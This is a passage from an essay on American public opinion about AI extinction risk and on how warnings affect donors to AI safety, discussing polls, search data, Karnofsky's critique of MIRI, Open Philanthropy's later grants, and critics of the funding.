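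Americans agree less on how tightly to restrict AI development. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent thought AI was already good enough and that companies should suspend its development to reduce the risks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. On this evidence, far more Americans would back the measures that MacAskill or Amodei favours than Yampolskiy's permanent ban.

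These answers took no effort or money to give, and people's behaviour looks rather different. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of adults use chatbots, and about a quarter use them daily, while majorities think AI is advancing too quickly. In YouGov's October 2025 poll, 58 per cent had used a chatbot and 53 per cent thought AI would probably destroy humanity, so at least 11 per cent of adults were in both groups.

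People who use chatbots may still sincerely worry about extinction. One person giving up ChatGPT doesn't measurably reduce the risk, just as one commuter selling a car doesn't measurably help the climate. Letters to representatives, votes and donations would be better evidence of sincerity, but there is little such evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at internet searches, which take at least a little effort. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. That fits the view that people respond to harm they can picture, although a search may reflect curiosity about the news more than a wish to act.

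### Donors

The evidence on donors is limited and consists mostly of public remarks by a few funders, advisers and critics. Donors rarely explain why they turned a cause down, and nobody appears to have run an experiment on how extinction warnings affect giving.

The most detailed account of a possible funder's doubts is a 2012 Less Wrong post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He explained why he wouldn't recommend giving money to the Singularity Institute. He didn't dismiss the danger of AI, but one of his objections used the fragility claim against the Institute. If a small mistake in an AI's goals could be fatal, he argued, it would be extremely dangerous to build a powerful AI around goals that some group believed it had got exactly right. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from such an attempt at more than 90 per cent.

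Karnofsky also thought the Institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, a tool that works out an answer and shows it to a person, as a map program suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He doubted that the organisation was well suited to its mission, and he rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. Goertzel's critics had made a similar calculation two years earlier.

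He later changed his mind about how important AI risk was, and the foundation he went on to lead, Open Philanthropy, became a major funder of the same institute, by then renamed MIRI. It gave $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outside expert in machine learning had been very impressed by one of MIRI's results. It made further grants in 2019 and 2020, including $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI's warning had stayed much the same, but the foundation seems to have changed its opinion of the problem and of the people working on it.

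Two more recent anecdotes suggest opposite effects on donors. MacAskill says the wealthy donor had equated AI safety with stopping AI, and may have lost interest because of the campaign for a halt. Scott Alexander, a writer who has also made grants for AI safety, recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it rather than newer groups with more impressive staff and famous supporters. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander took this to mean that MIRI says plainly that nobody should build superintelligence, while most of the field looks for the least bad compromise.

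Both stories could be typical. A donor who already fears AI may value an organisation that refuses to compromise, while one who likes technology may be put off. If so, an uncompromising message would bring in larger donations from fewer people, and whether it helped overall would depend on how rich those people were. But two anecdotes can't establish this, and MacAskill's is partly a guess about someone else's motives.

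A charity could learn more about small donors fairly easily by sending half of its mailing list a letter about extinction and the other half a letter about practical safeguards. If 2 per cent of people gave after one letter and 3 per cent after the other, about 3,800 letters of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The same method won't work for people who might give $50 million, because there are too few of them.

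The few large donors to AI safety matter a great deal. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving that year, published an appeal for more funders to support AI safety. The appeal suggests that many years of warnings had not brought in as many large donors as the field could use. It doesn't prove that the warnings failed, since any growing field wants more money, and some wealthy people may have stayed away because they assumed that existing funders were already giving enough.

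Critics find the same concentration of money suspicious. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that a small number of rich donors have paid for much of the alarm through grants to research groups and campaigners. Many of these donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has repeated this criticism. Coefficient Giving says it favours faster technological progress as well as AI safety, and it funds work on both.

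Weiss-Blatt and Sacks are right that the public would probably hear fewer warnings of extinction if nobody paid people to study the subject and talk about it. But the funding, like the motives of AI companies, doesn't show whether the warnings are true, and many of the people who give them held their views before the large grants began. Their opponents have money too. Trippenbach and colleagues describe several new American political funds that aim to elect legislators inclined to leave AI unregulated.
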